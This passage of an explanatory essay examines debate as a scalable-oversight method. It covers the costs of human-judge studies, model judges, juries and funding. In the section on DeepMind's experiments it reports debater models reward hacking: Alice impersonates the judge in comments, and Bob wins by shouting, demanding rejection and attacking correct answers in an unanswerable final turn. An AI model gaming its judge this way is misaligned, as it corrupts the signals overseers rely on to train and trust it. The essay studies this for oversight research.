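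A laboratory could train debaters in a similar way, first on crowd workers' verdicts and then on specialists'. But the cheap labels in this study came from a model, and people's errors may be more systematic. A dishonest debater can learn to exploit an error that many crowd workers share, and a few specialist verdicts may not reverse that learning. Label quality also seems to matter more relative to quantity as models improve. On MMLU questions, GPT-4o-mini reached about 92% accuracy after as few as ten labelled examples, so thousands of cheap labels could add little.

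The result doesn't apply to measuring how well people judge. A model may already encode the right answers, so training it on noisy labels can be enough to elicit them. In a measurement, averaging biased verdicts leaves the bias in place unless someone corrects for it.

### A study for $10,000

Suppose a team wants to know which of 20 versions of debate helps the public most, and whether the best ones beat consultancy. It has $10,000, not counting staff time. A usable crowd judgment costs $6.87, including the bonus, the platform's fee and replacements for excluded participants. The questions are about subjects people already have opinions on, and with consultancy, they answer about 49% correctly.

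| Stage | Human judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models write and judge 12,000 transcripts | none | $1,000 (assumed) |
| Pilot: 60 debates with two readers each | 120 | $824 |
| Main test: consultancy and two versions of debate | 1,053 | $7,234 |
| Check on the 18 rejected versions | 126 | $866 |
| **Total** | **1,299** | **$9,924** |

The team first has several models judge 300 debates under each version, with the answers presented in both orders. It ranks the versions by simulated accuracy and keeps the top two. Models then write and judge 2,000 more transcripts for each of these two versions and for consultancy. These transcripts can later serve as the large pool for prediction-powered inference.

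In the pilot, two people read each debate, so the team learns how often people agree with each other as well as with the models. With 120 judgments, the estimate of $\rho$ has a standard error of about 0.1, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.24 from 0.8 but not 0.24 from 0.35.

In the main test, three different people answer each question, one under each protocol, and each person answers both before and after reading. Comparing both versions of debate with consultancy requires a significance threshold of 0.025 rather than 0.05. Detecting a ten-point advantage would then take 468 judgments per protocol. If first answers predict final ones as well as they did for Carro and colleagues, regression adjustment would reduce this to 351. Without the adjustment, the main test alone would cost about $9,600.

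If the pilot suggests a correlation near 0.24, the team should keep all 351 judgments per protocol and treat any benefit from the simulated verdicts as a bonus of about 5%. If it suggests 0.8, about 200 would be enough, and the team could spend the $3,100 it saved on testing two more versions. The team should set the decision rule before looking at the pilot results, and use new participants in the main test.

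The last 126 judgments go to the rejected versions, with seven people reading debates under each. That is too few to learn much about any single version, but enough to estimate average accuracy across all the rejected versions to within about nine points either way. If people do as well with the rejected versions as with the two survivors, the team has reason to doubt the screen, though it would need a larger check to be sure. To detect an advantage of five points instead of ten, the team would need a main test about four times as large.

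## Whether the judge has to be human

The $10,000 study assumes that a developer needs to predict people's verdicts. That makes sense if people will judge the debates that train future systems. A team at Google DeepMind expects models to judge them instead, in which case slow studies with human judges would delay much less of the research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has argued that human judgment needs much more study.

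### Training against a model judge

In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team argues that people can't give verdicts fast enough for training. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Reading that many words would take about 31 hours at 400 words a minute. The team expects developers to use current models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

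A large developer could afford human judges for short transcripts. At the $6.87 estimated earlier for a crowd judgment, 100,000 verdicts would cost about $690,000. The wait for human verdicts is harder to avoid, because a model in training can't improve on its latest answers until they are judged. Using a model to simulate the judge would avoid the wait, but the verdicts would no longer come from people.

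The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model played two roles, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The baseline had no Bob. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which the other two versions used only to measure accuracy.

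| What earned Alice her reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Convincing the judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Convincing the judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Matching the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This is valuable because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't tell when to stop training.

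The baseline model's tricks were crude. Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Bob also learned judge hacking, winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. Even then, Bob used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They acknowledge that a word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

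Their defence is that developers will keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's behaviour doesn't matter if it makes her more accurate. A second experiment, in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, gives this some support. A critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. In one version it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. This result came from one set of runs with a single random seed, and the improvement can't continue indefinitely, because if the judge eventually rejected everything, good and bad solutions would earn the same reward and the model would have nothing to learn from.

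Neither experiment used human judges, who were unnecessary because mathematics has answer keys. Researchers can clearly make progress on debate this way. But the DeepMind team considers it an open question whether the benefits carry over to tasks without a checkable answer, which are the tasks developers would want debate for.

### Who checks the judge

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments enter at every stage of training. People curate the data, state preferences between answers, audit the finished systems and oversee them in use. The paper names five bottlenecks in this supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise.

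A model judge mostly relieves the shortage of human attention. It may also have more knowledge than the people it replaces, but it can't settle whose values should count, and it may have learned people's biases from their feedback. Questions such as whether a summary is fair have no established correct answer to check the judge against. The DeepMind team suggests using a stronger model's verdicts instead. That would show whether the weaker judge's verdicts match the stronger model's, but someone would still have to check whether the stronger model's verdicts match those of careful people.

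Developers need human verdicts on only a sample of debates, but those verdicts must be good enough to check a model against. Verdicts that good are expensive because they come from specialists with plenty of time.

The auditing that DeepMind leaves to people is also largely untested. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, points out that nearly all the outputs an auditor sees may be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. Auditors may also be unfamiliar with the code they are reviewing. If one output in 1,000 is bad, an experiment on auditors needs about 100,000 reviews to include 100 failures. Planting more failures would make the experiment affordable but remove much of the monotony that makes the real job difficult.

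### Errors that debaters can find

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving, then its chief scientist, looked for a protocol that would tolerate some of the systematic mistakes that debaters can learn to exploit. He assumed that people answer at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones.

In his protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions and replace people's answers to them with anything he likes. If $\mu$ describes how often each question $x$ comes up, and $R(x)=1$ marks a question that Bob has chosen, his choice must satisfy

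$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left(R(x)=1\right)\le\varepsilon$$

If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an argument that survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. A true conclusion can therefore stand even if people are wrong about some of the questions it depends on.

It is difficult to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. They might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer almost every argument toward those questions. Irving acknowledges that in this case, a low error rate on ordinary questions wouldn't make the protocol safe.

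A reader of the post also objected that questions about any one subject are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob may be able to rewrite every answer that matters. In the lease example, he could change all the answers about furnished flats and stay well within his limit. The objection assumes that Bob chooses which answers to change after seeing the question under debate, which the protocol appears to allow. The replies to the post don't resolve the objection.

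The same reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare people's ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. The second method needs no human study, but it sets the tolerance by convenience rather than by how often people are wrong.

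Irving is also particularly worried about judges' bias towards optimism. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on AI systems that do safety research, and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Judges who share that hope would reward overoptimistic research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence, so judges could be right about each result and still be too confident in the overall conclusion.

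### Juries

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposed having several people judge each debate. If five jurors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But Voudouris warned that a jury can amplify an error its members share.

Suppose that each juror is right on 80% of ordinary questions but only 30% of questions that trigger a common bias, and that their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

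| Share of questions that trigger the bias | One judge right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 70% | 79% |
| 60% | 50% | 47% |

The jury does better than a single judge until about half of the questions trigger the bias, and worse after that. If debaters learn to steer towards the bias, a jury could therefore be less accurate than a single judge while costing five times as much. Adding jurors lowers accuracy further on questions that each juror will probably get wrong. If each juror has a 30% chance of being right, a jury of five has a 16% chance.

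Shared mistakes also limit juries of small language models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right only slightly more often than the best single model (89.61% vs. 89.55%), because the top models made mostly the same mistakes.

People may differ from one another more than these models do. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, a weighted vote of four people beat their average score by nine points on QuALITY and by nearly three on MMLU. But nobody had trained the model to exploit what the four had in common. To find out how well juries judge when debaters are trained to win, researchers would need several people to judge each debate.

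### Asking people for very little

One possible compromise from theory is to have people decide only a small part of each debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict, provided that the honest side plays well.

1. Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation.
2. Bob either accepts all of it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
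3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then checks the result of that step against its two inputs.

For a computation with $s$ steps, the pointer takes about $\log_2 s$ bits, and the result and its inputs take three more. The judge therefore reads at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a computation with a million steps. No method can do much better in general. If the answer depends on every bit of an $n$-bit input, the judge has to read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits.

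Software could follow the pointer, leaving a person only one step to check. In the lease example, Alice would explain how every clause affects the tenant's right to leave, and Bob would dispute only her claim that the flat is unfurnished. The tenant could check the schedule without reading the other forty pages. This weakens the argument that long outputs make human judges impractical, although human verdicts might still be too slow to use at every step of training.

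The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, and this matters more when the verdict depends on a single step. If a human judge would wrongly reject 1% of correct steps, a correct 1,000-step argument from Alice would have about ten vulnerable steps, and a dishonest Bob who can predict which ones will nearly always win. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, about 63% of such arguments would contain at least one vulnerable step, if the errors are independent.

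Researchers would therefore need to measure how often people misjudge the steps that a skilled opponent picks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 judgments without an error. Each might take a minute, so the study could be cheap, but someone would first have to train the opponent. The open problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include the behaviour of real language models, debaters with limited computing power, and the use of human value judgments.

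### Whether the debaters are the scarce input

Another possibility is that human studies have told researchers little because the debaters weren't good enough. In the studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al., judges often went wrong because the honest debater used the evidence badly. On this view, running the same study with more judges would measure its debaters more precisely, but better debaters will soon replace them.

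Experiments with model judges lend this some support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to debate QuALITY stories and tracked the accuracy of a model judge as the debater improved. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reported that debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. The researchers had also trained the judge for the task, after an earlier model judge agreed with the AI system arguing before it about 90% of the time.

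Better debaters aren't enough, though. In two further experiments, the DeepMind team rewarded Bob using the true answers, which he never saw. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, so in this case the judge was the constraint. The critic can also be the constraint, as in the pairings from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* where it was no better than the judge.

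In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of the wrong debate verdicts. A better debater might reduce these errors but probably wouldn't eliminate them. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* also raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, training will make models compelling faster than it makes them accurate.

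Anthropic (2023) described a design in which the judge trains extensively on questions with known answers while the debaters train through self-play. With human judges, this design would take many more hours per person than any crowd study, and the results would apply to professional overseers rather than to the public.

The case for stronger debaters supports repeating human studies as models improve, but it is a weak reason to postpone them. The researchers who trained the back-stabbing critic published its debates on 20 questions at six points in training. As a small first test, a team could show these debates to people who know enough mathematics to follow them and see whether the participants' accuracy falls as the critic learns. Twenty questions are too few for a general estimate, but they could show whether tricks that fool a small model also fool people.

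### What each view leaves to people

| If this is right | Models can help settle | People are still needed to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Models will judge the training debates | Which rules keep a model judge accurate on tasks with answer keys | Whether auditors catch rare failures, and whether the judge agrees with careful people on other tasks |
| Human judgment remains the standard | Which protocols are worth testing | Which errors people share, and whether discussion, juries or weighting by confidence reduces them |
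| A few human judgments per decision are enough | Whether debaters can find the faulty step | How often people misjudge the steps that debaters choose |
| Strong debaters are the scarce input | How training changes debaters | Whether each stronger generation makes people more accurate or easier to fool |

UK AISI proposes several experiments in its agenda. One is to test cross-examination again, since Barnes and Christiano found it useful but Michael and colleagues left it out. This is hard with human debaters because nobody can save a copy of a person's mind and question it later. Another is to run human-participant experiments on prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol meant to prevent some obfuscated arguments. A third is to test how small changes to a protocol's inputs affect the verdict, because the theory requires that small changes not alter it drastically.

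Irving thinks that scalable oversight experiments since the original debate work have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He has called for datasets designed to expose the problem and for more studies with human participants.

### Money for human experiments

The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities, is the most obvious source of money for this work. It awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The smallest grant would pay for the $10,000 study several times over. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists cognitive science among the fields funded, but none of the three projects it describes in detail studies human judges.

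According to that announcement, a new round of applications would open in the summer. UK AISI has since closed applications and said it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It has also looked for collaborators among cognitive scientists. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues planned a half-day workshop that would cover how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones. The workshop would end with ways to get funding from the institute or work with it.

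Some of the people who made the case for human experiments now focus on other research. Irving and other members of UK AISI's alignment team left to found Resolution, a nonprofit that relies mainly on theory and automated research. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's first round at recent exchange rates. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from theorists, empirical researchers and engineers. Resolution's research plans include empirical work on debate, which could involve human judges, but its founding announcement doesn't include a dedicated program for them.
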